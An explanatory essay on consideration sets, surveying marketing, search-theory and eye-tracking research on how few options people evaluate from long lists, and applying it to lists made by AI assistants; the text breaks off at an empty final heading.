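# Consideration sets: how few of the options they are shown people evaluate, and what this means for choosing from AI-made lists

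## The stages between a long list and a choice

A consideration set is the group of options that a person seriously compares before choosing one. Marketing researchers have studied these sets since the 1960s, mostly to explain how people buy things such as shampoo, coffee and cars. They find that buyers consider only a handful of the dozens or hundreds of options on sale. The same idea applies to any long list, including one made by AI. Someone who asks an assistant for fifty suggestions and picks one has usually weighed only a few of them.

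### From fifty flats to one

A person who wants a week by the sea asks an AI assistant for holiday flats. The assistant returns 50, each with a photo, a price, a rating and a short description. These 50 flats are the presented list, which is everything the person sees or could scroll to. Its length is N, so here N = 50.

The person scrolls for a while and stops. The flats they look at, however briefly, make up the seen set. Suppose there are 20 (this and later figures are illustrative). The person looks at most of them for a second or two. They glance at a cue, a feature they can read quickly and use to judge a flat without evaluating it fully, such as its price, the brand of the letting agency or its rank in the list. They then apply a screening rule, a simple test on one or a few cues that keeps or discards an option, such as "under 120 euros a night" or "two bedrooms and a balcony".

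The five remaining flats are the consideration set, whose size is k. The person opens their pages, reads the reviews and looks at the map. They then make a compensatory comparison, weighing all the features together so that a strong one can make up for a weak one, and book a flat. A stage's coverage is the share of the presented list that reaches it. Here it is 20/50, or 40%, for the seen set and k/N = 5/50, or 10%, for the consideration set.

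Screening can eliminate a flat that would win a compensatory comparison. Suppose a person scores flats from 0 to 10 on price, location and comfort, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A seafront flat at 130 euros scores 4, 10 and 9, for a total of 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.4. A flat ten minutes inland at 95 euros scores 8, 6 and 6, for a total of 6.8. If the person first screens out flats above 120 euros, they discard the seafront flat before they have taken in its location.

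Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, put the two steps into one formula. The probability that a person chooses option a is the probability that they form a certain consideration set C, multiplied by the probability that they choose a from C. Where several sets are possible, one adds up the products over every set that contains a:

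P(a) = Σ P(C) × P(a | C)

A flat's chance of being booked is its chance of being considered times its chance of being booked once considered. If one person in fifty considers the flat at rank 37, and half of those people book it, its overall chance is 1%. A better kitchen could at most double that, to 2%, if everyone who considered the flat booked it.

In 2008 Buick tied with Lexus at the top of a J. D. Power dependability study, and *Consumer Reports* ranked it first among American cars. Yet Hauser and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of consumers in California, and about half nationwide, rejected cars from General Motors, Buick's maker, without evaluating them, so improvements in the cars made no difference to those buyers.

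Screening is also fast. Hauser and colleagues describe an MIT study in which respondents sorted 100 vehicle profiles into ones they would consider, ones they would not, and ones they were unsure about. They sorted the first 50 in silence and talked through the rest. Of the respondents, 87% took less than 8 seconds per vehicle, and independent judges concluded that 76% had used a simple rule. The study doesn't show how far down a list people go when they are free to stop, because the task required an answer on every card.

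The staged account fits long lists better than short ones. A company that needs a high-speed printer and has only a few models to choose from may well evaluate all of them in full. People are more likely to use simple rules when there are many products and features, when time is short, and early in a decision, and less likely once they are down to the finalists. Someone choosing among fifty flats with a dozen features each would probably screen them. People also move back and forth between stages, and may reconsider a flat they had dismissed if their favourite has no free dates.

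### Where the idea came from

Paulssen's *The Consideration Set* traces the concept to a 1963 book by John Howard, who remarked that the number of brands a consumer would consider is probably smaller than the number available. Howard and Jagdish Sheth built this observation into a general theory of buying, which they published as a book in 1969. In a summary written just before the book, they call the brands that a buyer treats as real alternatives the "evoked set". It is a fraction of the brands the buyer knows, and a still smaller fraction of the brands on the market. Two buyers may have quite different sets, and a set can cross industry categories. For example, one person may see Sanka coffee, Ovaltine and Tetley's tea as three ways to satisfy the same want.

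Their buyer shops for the same things week after week, learns which brands are worth having, drops any that disappoint, and in time hardly deliberates. The evoked set is therefore held in memory. A person looking at 50 unfamiliar flats has no such memory and has to build the set from the list in front of them. Later researchers widened the term to cover this case. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) defines the consideration set as the brands that a consumer considers seriously when making a purchase or consumption decision, wherever those brands came from. It adds that researchers have used quite a few different working definitions, which matters for the numbers below.

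Consideration sets became a practical tool in the 1970s because companies wanted to spend less on test markets. A manufacturer would sell a new packaged product in a few places for a while, often at a cost of one to two million dollars, and many products failed at that point. Researchers developed a cheaper substitute, the laboratory test market, in which consumers shop in a simulated store and a statistical model turns their preferences into a sales forecast. According to Hauser and colleagues, the researchers soon found that the average consumer did not consider all the brands on the market, and that the forecasts were accurate only when the model predicted each person's choice from within that person's consideration set. They needed a separate model of how a new product would enter the set.

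Suppose a new deodorant would win one purchase in five among people who consider it alongside four others, but only 30% of people ever consider it. Its share is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. A model that assumes everyone compares every option leaves out the 30%, so its forecast doesn't reflect how real shoppers choose. The manufacturer also needs to know the two factors separately, because advertising and distribution mostly raise the percentage of people who consider the deodorant, while product quality mostly raises how often those people choose it.

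Alvin Silk and Glen Urban described the best-known of these systems, sold as ASSESSOR, in *Pre-Test-Market Evaluation of New Packaged Goods* (1978). According to *The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System*, after about a decade the firm behind it had used it on 450 new products and had helped clients cut their failure rate in test markets by almost half. That record covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the consideration stage contributed. Hauser had tried to measure that contribution directly in 1978, and estimated that the consideration set alone accounted for roughly four-fifths of the uncertainty a choice model could explain.

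### How small the sets are

The figure researchers quote most often comes from laboratory test markets, where the average consumer considered 4 of the 32 deodorants on the market. For cars and trucks, Hauser and colleagues put the typical set at 5 to 6 out of more than 350. Two decades earlier, Hauser and Wernerfelt gave a median of 4 shampoos out of more than 30, and 2 to 5 cars out of more than 160.

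| Product | On the market | Considered | Share considered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deodorants | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | Hauser and colleagues |
| Shampoos | more than 30 | 4 | at most 13% | Hauser and Wernerfelt |
| Cars | more than 160 | 2 to 5 | about 1 to 3% | Hauser and Wernerfelt |
| Cars and trucks | more than 350 | 5 to 6 | under 2% | Hauser and colleagues |

Hauser and Wernerfelt also tabulated 46 average set sizes, half from published studies and half from the ASSESSOR database, where a typical study had 300 to 600 respondents. The smallest is 2.0 (cars in Norway) and the largest 8.1 (cars in the United States). Deodorant appears twice, at 3.0 and 3.9, so the famous "4" is about right. The American figure of 8.1 is hard to reconcile with the "two to five" cars in their own text, or with the later figure of 5 to 6, so all of these are best treated as rough. Six of the 23 published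 figures count the brands people bought over one or two years, not the brands they considered.

The list of vehicles is about eleven times as long as the list of deodorants, but people consider only one or two more vehicles than deodorants. This pattern is more reliable than any single number in the data. Hauser and Wernerfelt explain this kind of result by saying that evaluating one more brand takes effort and is likely to add little.

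The percentages do not carry over directly to a list on a screen. Nobody showed these consumers all 350 vehicles. They had forgotten some and never come across others, so part of the drop from 350 to 6 happened before they made any judgement. Someone shown 50 flats on a phone could in principle look at every one. But they know none of them beforehand, so a flat drops out only if they at least glimpse it and reject it, or stop scrolling before they reach it.

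### A different question from choice overload

A related line of research is on choice overload, the hypothesis that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. In its best-known experiment, at a tasting table in a grocery store, 3% of the shoppers who stopped later bought a jam when the table held 24 jams, compared with 30% when it held 6.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of longer lists was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), but individual experiments differed widely, with some finding harm and others a benefit. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, did find a significant overall effect of choice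 overload once they took into account the conditions that strengthen or weaken it. Zhang and Xu write that many still regard the findings as inconsistent, even at the level of meta-analysis.

The size of the consideration set does not depend on who is right about choice overload. Researchers who study overload vary the length of the list and record whether people buy and how satisfied they are, but they do not usually record how many options each person compared. Satisfaction is not a measure of that number, since a shopper could be delighted with a jam after tasting 2 of the 24 or miserable after tasting them all. Scheibehenne and colleagues explain that overload researchers tend to use unfamiliar products because people with a firm favourite would search selectively and ignore most of the assortment. Researchers who study consideration sets want to measure that selective search.

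### What changes when an AI system makes the list

Long lists existed before AI assistants. Hauser and colleagues note that the website of the retailer Best Buy carried 181 flat-panel televisions in March 2009. But someone had to design, build and ship each of those televisions, and a shop has reason to drop the ones that do not sell. An AI system that has written ten slogans or ten draft emails can write another hundred for very little money. When it lists flats, the number available sets a limit, but a person can ask for 200 instead of 50 with only a few words.

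Examining the options has not become faster in the same way. At 8 seconds each, the upper end for most respondents in the MIT study, a person could screen 50 flats in under 7 minutes, but 200 would take almost 27 minutes and 1,000 more than two hours. If serious comparison means spending 5 minutes on each flat to read its page and reviews and check its surroundings on a map, 5 flats take 25 minutes and all 50 take over four hours. Someone who compares only 5 flats covers 10% of a list of 50, 2.5% of a list of 200 and 0.5% of a list of 1,000.

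That arithmetic assumes k is fixed. People might consider more options when more are on offer, and the comparison of deodorants with vehicles is only weak evidence that they would not, since the two differ in price and much else besides the number of options. Tools can also reduce the effort of looking. Hauser and colleagues made this point about online shopping, where filters by price or screen size take over some of the work. An assistant could go further and put the 50 flats in a comparison table. The person would then get through more flats per minute, but only on the features the assistant had picked, and a flat whose main attraction was missing from the columns would be as easy to pass over as one at the bottom of the list.

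## Why people stop before they have looked at everything

Hauser and Wernerfelt argued that people consider few brands because each additional one takes effort and adds little. In the model they built on this idea, a sensible buyer considers several brands but far from all of them.

### The gain from one more option

Let u₁ to uₙ be the values, net of price, of the options a person is already considering, and let d be the effort of considering one more, in the same units. The person adds another option if

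E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > d

where E means the expected value, an average over everything the options might turn out to be worth. The left-hand side is the expected improvement in the best of the set, so a new option with a mediocre average can still earn a place if it has a fair chance of being excellent.

Suppose the values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One unit is then roughly the gap between a middling flat and one that beats 84% of the others. If each option costs 0.1 to consider, the sums come out like this:

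| Options compared | Expected best | Gain from the last one | Expected best minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.564 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.282 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.183 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.134 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.104 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.085 | 0.65 |

Evaluating the sixth option is worth slightly more than the effort, and evaluating the seventh is worth less, so the person stops at six. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the list. If the list grows from ten options to ten thousand, the person still stops at six, and the share of options they evaluate falls from 60% to 0.06%.

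Halving the effort to 0.05 raises the number of options the person evaluates from six to ten, with an expected best of 1.54. Doubling it to 0.2 cuts the number to three. The number depends on the ratio of effort to spread, so halving the spread has the same effect as doubling the effort. An assistant that has already dropped the poor flats may well return a list with half the spread, and the person then has good reason to compare only three.

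### Trying an option and keeping it

Hauser and Wernerfelt distinguish two kinds of effort in considering an option. A buyer makes the first only once, to find out what the option is like, for instance by tasting a wine or asking an expert about it. The second recurs with every choice, because each wine the buyer keeps in mind is one more to think about before dinner. A new wine is worth trying only if the expected gain per dinner outweighs the recurring effort plus a share of the one-time effort. Once the buyer has tried it, only the recurring effort matters in deciding whether to keep considering it.

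Their example is Retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin. Suppose one dinner in ten is Greek, Retsina beats the next best wine by 0.8 on those evenings, and keeping it in the cellar takes 0.05 of effort per dinner (the numbers are illustrative). The average gain is 0.08 per dinner, so a buyer who already knows the wine keeps it. If learning about it takes another 1.0 of effort, spread over twenty dinners, the total effort rises to 0.10 per dinner. That is more than the gain, so a buyer who doesn't know the wine never tries it.

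Someone booking a single holiday can't divide the effort of evaluating flats across later choices, as a diner can across later dinners. Hauser and Wernerfelt note that in the older theory of search, which the economist George Stigler began in 1961, buyers who have finished looking know which option is best and have no reason to remember the others. The person booking therefore keeps the set of flats in mind only while choosing. The arithmetic in the table still works for a one-off choice if the person decides in advance how many flats to open and the spread represents how much the flats turn out to differ on a closer look.

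### Stopping at good enough

Few people decide in advance how many options they will look at. Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that they go through the options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Economists call the standard for "good enough" a reservation value.

A person can pick the standard by habit, but there is also a best one. If the best option so far is worth R, the next one improves on it only when its value z is above R, and then by z − R. The person should go on looking while the average improvement, counting the many cases where it is zero, exceeds the effort of looking, and the best standard is the R at which the two are equal:

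E[max(z − R, 0)] = cost of looking at one more

If values are standard normal and each look takes effort worth 0.1, R is about 0.90. Roughly 18% of options are at least that good, so on a long list the person looks at 5.4 on average and ends up with one worth 1.45. Subtracting the effort leaves 0.90, compared with 0.67 for the person who always opens six, because someone who finds an excellent flat on the second try can stop there. Halving the effort per look raises R to about 1.26 and the average number of looks to nearly ten. Again the length of the list makes no difference, except that on a short one the person may reach the end without finding anything good enough and have to go back to the best they saw.

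The calculation assumes that all unopened options look alike. Martin Weitzman worked out in 1979 what to do when some look more promising than others. The same equation gives each option a reservation value, based on the cost of opening it and its range of possible values. The person opens the option with the highest reservation value first, then the next highest, and stops when the best value found so far is higher than every remaining reservation value.

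Suppose someone is choosing between two homes scored from 0 to 10, and the effort of opening a page is equivalent to losing 0.2 points. The first is a chain apartment with an expected score of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is an odd-looking cottage with an expected score of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The apartment's reservation value is 7.0 and the cottage's is 8.3, so the person should open the cottage's page first, although its expected score is lower. If the cottage scores above 7, which has a 40% chance of happening, they never open the apartment's page. The same rule gives people a reason to stop partway down a list that an assistant has sorted with the most promising options first.

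The rules produce different browsing patterns. Someone who compares six options and then picks the best will usually go back to an earlier one, since the last one they looked at is the best only one time in six. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions for satisficers: they choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at all of them, and they are more likely to stop when the best option they have seen so far is better.

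### Watching people stop

Final choices alone cannot show which rule people follow. Caplin and Dean (2010) point out in *Enhanced Choice Experiments* that any record of such choices fits a person with no standards who takes the first thing they look at. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) recorded what people would have chosen at each moment before they finished.

Researchers showed students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words, such as "seven plus three minus two". Each sum was worth its answer in dollars, so the researchers knew the best option but the students had to work it out. The sums on each list had either three or seven operations. Most answers were small and a few were large, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. The students saw a graph of this distribution beforehand.

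In the main experiment 76 students worked through 1,066 lists. They had two minutes for each list and could change their selection whenever they liked. The computer then picked a random second from the two minutes, and the sum selected at that second became the student's choice. Two of these choices counted for payment. Students therefore did best by always selecting the best sum they had found so far, so their successive selections show how the search went.

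Students nearly always switched upwards. Only 10% of rounds contained a switch to a worse sum, which suggests that they worked out each sum properly before moving on. They also stopped according to value. Those who found a large sum early finished quickly, and those who switched most often took longest, which doesn't fit the idea that people give each list a fixed amount of time. Caplin and colleagues then estimated, for each kind of list, the value above which students tended to stop:

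| Sums on the list | Operations per sum | Missed the best sum | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $0.42 | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $3.69 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $1.62 | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $4.51 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $2.26 | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $8.30 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly sorted 82% to 90% of decisions to stop or continue for the simple sums and 78% to 81% for the hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the random payment time made it less worthwhile to keep looking, the researchers also ran an ordinary version with no time limit in which only the final choice counted. In that version, 22 students missed the best sum in 38% of 657 rounds and gave up an average of $3.12, or 17% of what they could have had. The pattern across lists was much the same.

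About half of the students in the main experiment worked down the screen consistently enough for the researchers to classify them as top-to-bottom searchers, and these students did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. In a smaller experiment, where sums of different lengths shared a list, students tended to start with the short ones. This is consistent with Weitzman's rule, because an option that takes less effort to examine has a higher reservation value.

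The theory predicts that people will settle for less when the sums are harder, because hard sums take more effort, and they did. But it also predicts the same stopping level for 10 simple sums as for 40, because the best level depends only on the cost of looking and the distribution of values, which were the same for both lists. In the ordinary version, the level still rose from $10.05 to $16.38. For both levels to be the best ones, working out a simple sum would have to cost a student about 32 cents on the short list and 6 cents on the long one.

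Students may have judged a sum by what they expected a list of that length to contain. With values drawn this way, the best of ten sums averages roughly $12 and the best of forty roughly $17, so $10 is a good find on a list of ten but a modest one on a list of forty. The researchers did not test this explanation. They do suggest that students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings, because the students also did not lower their standards as the two minutes ran out, even though the random payment time gave them reason to.

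A student who kept strictly to the levels in the table would work out about 7 of 10 simple sums and about 27 of 40, so k would grow almost in step with N. Students missed the best of 40 simple sums in 38% of rounds, but would have missed it in only about 11% if they had kept strictly to those levels, so they probably worked out fewer than 27 or made mistakes. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people look at the same number of options however long the list is.

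Evidence from real shopping is less favourable to satisficing. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, used a large set of browsing and purchase records to test whether shoppers who know the distribution of prices search one option at a time. They rejected that model, partly because of how shoppers returned to options they had seen earlier, and partly because the prices shoppers found did not affect whether they kept looking. A model in which shoppers decide in advance how many options to look at fitted better. Eye-tracking by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, points to a mixture of optimal search and satisficing. The laboratory task in which the options were sums may have favoured one-at-a-time search, since a sum has only one value to compare.

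### If looking gets cheaper as the list grows

So far, each further option has added the same search cost. In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) assume that each further option adds less than the one before. They model a person using an AI shopping assistant. The person makes some effort to describe what they want, but the description is imprecise. The assistant forms a belief about what they want and draws n products at random from that belief. The person then finds the best of the n, at a search cost of λ × ln n, where λ measures how tiresome searching is.

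The logarithm comes from information theory. Before looking, the person thinks each of the n products is equally likely to be the best, and afterwards they know which one is. The logarithm of n measures how much uncertainty this removes. Each doubling of the list therefore adds the same amount of effort, so going from 100 products to 200 adds no more than going from 5 to 10.

This assumption makes long lists far more attractive. If comparing six options takes 0.6 units of effort in total, as in the earlier example, but effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, then the seventh option adds about 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the hundredth adds about 0.003. The expected gain from each further option also shrinks, but the added effort shrinks nearly as fast, so the person would do best comparing well over a hundred options instead of six.

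In the model of Dong and colleagues, the best list length is e^(αd), where d is the number of dimensions along which wishes can differ and α depends on the two costs. For d = 15 and α = 0.15, they report a best list of 15 products, but their formula gives e^2.25, or about 9. A best list of 15 would need an α of about 0.18. Both lists are longer than most of the consideration sets that marketing researchers have found.

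They also show how a better description can replace a longer list. When it takes more effort to explain what one wants, the best list gets longer, and when searching takes more effort, it is better to explain more and look at fewer products. If the assistant's picks lean further towards the stated wishes than its belief alone would suggest, and there are many dimensions, it is best to use only the kind of effort that is easier. The user then either describes the wish carefully and gets one product, or describes nothing and searches.

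The results come from mathematics and simulation, with no data on how people use such lists. The model also assumes that the person always finds the best product on the list, but the students in the experiments, given 40 hard sums, usually did not find the best option. If a person looks at only 5 of the 15 products, the other 10 help them little.

How many options people evaluate therefore depends heavily on how the effort grows as options are added, and nobody in this literature has measured that. Hauser and Wernerfelt assumed that each option takes the same effort, as when reading reviews for 15 flats takes about three times as long as reading them for 5. They thought the effort per option might even rise as the set grows, because people can hold only so much in memory, and that would make the sets smaller still. Effort could plausibly grow logarithmically when a person can rule out many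 options at once, for example by filtering on price.

### Whether small sets are rational

Hauser and Wernerfelt claim that shoppers behave, on average, roughly as if they worked out expected values, not that they actually do so. To test this, they let the ratio of effort to spread vary from person to person along a skewed curve and checked whether the model could reproduce how many people consider two brands, three brands and so on. Among 299 deodorant buyers, 32% considered one or two brands, 32% three and 23% four, and the model gave 31%, 34% and 20%. It also passed a statistical test for plastic wraps, laundry detergents and refrigerated juices. It failed that test in some larger studies, with more than 900 respondents, although its curves looked similar to the observed ones.

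This good fit is weak evidence because the researchers did not measure effort separately. They chose its average and variation to match the set sizes, so high effort can explain why someone considers two brands, and low effort why someone considers eight. The stopping experiments are a stricter test because the researchers controlled the values. In those experiments, the students responded sensibly to difficulty but set different standards for identical sums.

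Hauser and colleagues argue that buyers lose little by considering only five or six cars, because the best of those is close in value to the best of 350. They don't measure the difference. If values were normally distributed and the six were a random sample, the claim would be wrong, because the expected best of six is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the expected best of 350 is about 2.93. The claim requires buyers to choose the six well. If they used a cue that had a correlation of 0.7 with true value, the expected best of the six would be about 2.6, which is close to the best of 350. Whether a small set is sensible therefore depends more on how the options were screened than on its size.

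The calculation also assumes that people know how much the options vary. In the table above, someone who thinks the spread is half its true size will compare three options instead of six, and their net result falls from 0.67 to 0.55. Someone who thinks it is twice its true size will compare ten and get 0.54. Misjudging the spread by a factor of two reduces the net result by about a fifth, so a rough estimate is good enough.

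But the students had a graph of the distribution, while a person reading an assistant's list has to guess the spread from the first few flats they open. If the top three are nearly identical, the person may conclude that the other 47 are much the same, book one of the three, and miss a seafront flat at the same price at rank 37.

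## What the eyes land on when many options are shown at once

In the experiments with sums, the computer stored only changes of selection, so it had no record of answers that a student worked out and rejected. An eye-tracker records rejected options too, because it films a person's eyes and calculates, many times a second, which point on a screen or shelf they are looking at.

### Looks, returning looks and consideration

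The eyes move in quick jumps and rest in between. Researchers call a rest a fixation if the gaze stays on an option for a minimum time, which Reutskaja and colleagues set at 50 milliseconds. A later look at the same option is a refixation. The seen set is all the options that get at least one fixation.

People can hardly compare a flat they have never heard of seriously without looking at it, but shoppers can also draw on their memory of brands. In *Measuring the Value of Point-of-Purchase Marketing with Commercial Eye-Tracking Data*, Chandon, Hutchinson and colleagues estimated that for juices and detergents, attention in the store doubles, on average, the probability that a shopper will consider a brand, compared with memory alone.

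Looking at an option does not prove that a person considered it. For *Using Eye Tracking to Trace a Cognitive Process*, Gidlöf and Wallin put camera helmets on shoppers in a Swedish supermarket and sent them to shelves that held 90 kinds of pasta. They asked 25 shoppers to buy any pasta they liked and 15 to fetch one particular pasta. The shoppers who could choose looked at 23 kinds on average in 21 seconds. Those fetching a particular pasta looked at 25 kinds in 20 seconds, although they had nothing to compare.

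The two groups did differ in how often they went back. Of the 25 buyers, 10 (40%) returned to the same product at least three times, compared with 2 of the 15 fetchers (13%). With so few people, the gap is only suggestive. Return looks are also ambiguous, since people go back to products they have forgotten or left before taking them in.

### Sixteen snacks in three seconds

Reutskaja and colleagues recruited 41 students at the California Institute of Technology, who fasted for three hours beforehand. Each student first rated 70 familiar snacks from −5 to 5. They then made 75 choices from photographs on a screen, 25 each from sets of 4, 9 and 16 snacks in random positions. They had three seconds per choice, with a beep after two. At the end, the researchers drew one trial at random. The student could eat the snack they had chosen in that trial, or lost $3 if they had missed the deadline.

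| Snacks shown | Snacks seen | Coverage | Chose the best snack seen | Same, if picking at random from those seen | Quality of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 83% | 76% | 30% | 71% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 54% | 73% | 20% | 58% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 34% | 69% | 18% | 50% |

The last column uses a scale on which the average snack in the set scores 0 and the student's favourite scores 100%. Students chose well among the snacks they saw, but they saw a smaller share of the set as it grew. With 16 snacks on the screen, they saw their favourite during the first pass in only 43% of trials. Multiplying that by the 69% suggests they chose it about 30% of the time. The quality of their choices fell less than this figure implies because a set of 16 usually holds several snacks that a student likes almost as much as the favourite.

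Students adapted a little to the larger sets by shortening each fixation from 373 to 310 milliseconds and spending about 1.5 seconds finding new snacks instead of 1.1. These changes let them look at 2.2 more snacks when the screen held 12 more. They also left time unused, responding after about two seconds on average, probably because they feared the $3 penalty.

Students also lost track of good snacks. They chose the best snack 83% of the time if it was the last new one they looked at, but only 38% of the time if they had seen it four looks earlier. They were good at judging whether the snack in front of them beat the best so far, so Reutskaja and colleagues suspect that they remembered seeing something better but could not find it again.

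People might screen some options without looking at them directly, because they can pick up colour and shape from the corner of the eye. The researchers checked whether students' first looks landed on snacks they liked. The snacks those looks landed on averaged 7% to 10% on the same scale, barely better than a random draw. Later looks in the first pass were no better than earlier ones.

A snack's position mattered more. Position bias is the tendency to look at and pick options because of where they are, apart from their quality. Before each trial, students had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen. In the sets of nine and 16, 95% of first looks then went to the central snack or the central four. Students chose the middle snack of nine about 60% more often than the average position, or roughly 18% of the time instead of 11%. They chose each of the central four snacks in the set of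 16 about 25% more often than average.

The researchers sorted the trials by how well the positions of the snacks a student liked matched the places that student tended to look. Quality was 91% in the best-matched quarter of trials and 30% in the worst-matched quarter. Since the computer placed the snacks at random, position must have caused the difference in choices. But the size of the central advantage depends partly on the cross, which made students start from the middle, and web pages do not make people start there.

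### Three rules for when to stop looking

Reutskaja and colleagues compared three rules that students might have used to decide when to stop looking. Under full search, a student looks at new snacks until none are left or time is nearly up, then picks the best one seen. If students did this, the chance that a new snack was the last one they looked at would stay at zero and then jump to 100%. Instead, it rose steadily with each new snack, reaching 87% at the fourth in sets of 4 and 50% at the eighth in sets of 16.

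If students were satisficing, their chance of stopping their search at a snack should jump from zero to 100% at the rating that counts as good enough. Instead, the chance rose gradually with the rating and never passed 50%, even when the researchers counted only the first two seconds. Averaging over students with different standards could explain the gradual rise but not the 50% limit, because any student with a standard that a snack could meet would have stopped at the snacks they liked best.

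A hybrid of the two rules fitted better. After looking at each new snack, the student stops with a probability that rises with the time elapsed and the value of the best snack so far. They then pick the best one they have seen, with some errors. Simulations of this rule closely matched the students' behaviour, except that simulated decisions in sets of 4 were about 0.3 seconds too early. The researchers had tuned the simulation to match decision times and quality, so the number of looks is a more independent check. The simulation slightly overestimated that number.

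### Up to 36 snacks and no deadline

Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021) removed the extreme three-second limit in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*. Their 49 participants, also hungry, each made 200 choices from sets of 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks and took as long as they liked. Afterwards they rated all 80 snacks in the experiment from −3 to 3.

People still left snacks unseen. The share they looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points for every snack added, or 41 points between the smallest set (9 snacks) and the largest (36). For example, if someone looked at 8 of 9 snacks, on this trend they would look at about 17 of 36 (48%), so the number seen would roughly double while the set quadrupled. People also took about 85 milliseconds longer for each added snack.

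In 84% of trials, participants chose the highest-rated snack they had seen, and set size made no difference. The design may have inflated that figure in two ways. The scale had only seven levels, so several snacks in a large set often shared the top rating, and choosing any of them counted as a success. People also rated the snacks after choosing, and someone who has just picked the same chocolate bar twenty times may rate it higher as a result.

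Thomas and colleagues rejected strict satisficing based on Dean's prediction that satisficers choose the last option they look at. In trials where people left some snacks unseen, they chose the last one they looked at only 44% of the time. They were more likely to stop the longer they had been looking and the higher the best value they had seen. This fits the hybrid rule, which Thomas and colleagues call probabilistic satisficing.

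Satisficing explained choices among sums much better, plausibly because sums take more effort to evaluate. A glance at a familiar snack takes a third of a second, so it makes sense to keep looking for a while even after finding a good one, whereas working out a seven-step sum is laborious. The rejection of satisficing for snacks is therefore weak evidence about options that take minutes to evaluate. Marketing researchers have not abandoned the idea either. *A Satisficing Choice Model* (Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, 2012) bases its model of choice on it.

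### Where the two snack studies disagree

| | Reutskaja and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3 seconds | no limit |
| Appearances of each snack | about 10 | more than 50 |
| Ratings | before the choices, 11 levels | after the choices, 7 levels |
| Did the eyes favour liked snacks? | slightly | yes, increasingly during a trial |
| Did position change choices? | yes, in favour of the centre | no effect of row or column |

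In the study without a deadline, each extra rating point raised the chance that a person looked at a snack by 2 percentage points, so people were about 12 percentage points more likely to look at the most liked snacks than the least liked. This preference grew as the trial went on. In the three-second study, people had a slight preference for looking at higher-rated snacks, but it did not grow.

The difference could be due to time, because a person needs a moment to notice where the promising snacks are. It could also be due to repetition, because the participants with no deadline saw each snack more than 50 times in a session. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that these participants could have learned to search for specific snacks. Neither experiment varied the time limit while holding everything else fixed, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the deadline.

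The studies disagree about position partly because they tested different things. Thomas and colleagues tested whether people chose snacks steadily more or less often from one row or column to the next. This test would detect a preference for the top left but miss a preference for the middle, because choices would drop equally toward both edges. Their null result therefore doesn't contradict the central advantage in the other study.

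Position probably matters more under time pressure. Participants with no deadline began at the centre, moved to the upper left and then worked downwards, and position influenced their gaze less as the trial went on. If a person has time for only five looks, the first one or two make up a large part of what they see.

People leave options unseen even when they have time to look at them all. Students who had 3 seconds to choose from 4 snacks needed only 1.5 seconds to look at all of them, but saw 3.3 on average. Participants with no time limit also skipped snacks.

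### Shelves and shop pages

The pasta buyers looked at 26% of the 90 kinds, a smaller share than the students looked at among 16 snacks, although the buyers had about ten times as long. They spent nearly a second in total on each product they looked at. Pierre Chandon similarly estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *visual equity being front and centre increases sales* that customers never look at about two-thirds of products.

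Gidlöf (2015), in *Visual attention during decision-making in natural environments*, reports that supermarket shoppers made poorer choices than they could have, and that the products they failed to look at included some that better suited their preferences. Looking at more products did not seem to improve their choices. People can easily miss a good option because nothing about it attracts the eye, which fits the weak peripheral screening in the snack study.

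Packaging and layout strongly influence where people look. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combines 122 measurements of eye movements during decisions and concludes that visual factors, such as position, surface size and how much an option stands out, matter at least as much as preferences and similar mental factors. In the study with no deadline, people also looked more at snacks that filled more of their picture, though they did not choose them more often.

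In a 2017 working paper, *Split-Second Decisions During Online Information Search*, Lu and Hutchinson tracked the eyes of female undergraduates who had five minutes to shop on the website of the clothing retailer American Apparel. The opening page showed 30 products and a set of category links. Students went on to visit about one fewer page for every 20 extra fixations they made on this one. The five-minute limit made some trade-off of this kind inevitable.

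In a second experiment, the researchers used a page from the retailer Forever 21 and arranged the products separately for each shopper, using preferences she had stated beforehand. Shoppers whose least-liked products came first made more fixations and looked further down the page than those who saw their favourites first. The hybrid rule predicts this, because finding a good product early makes stopping more likely.

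### Whether looking makes an option more attractive

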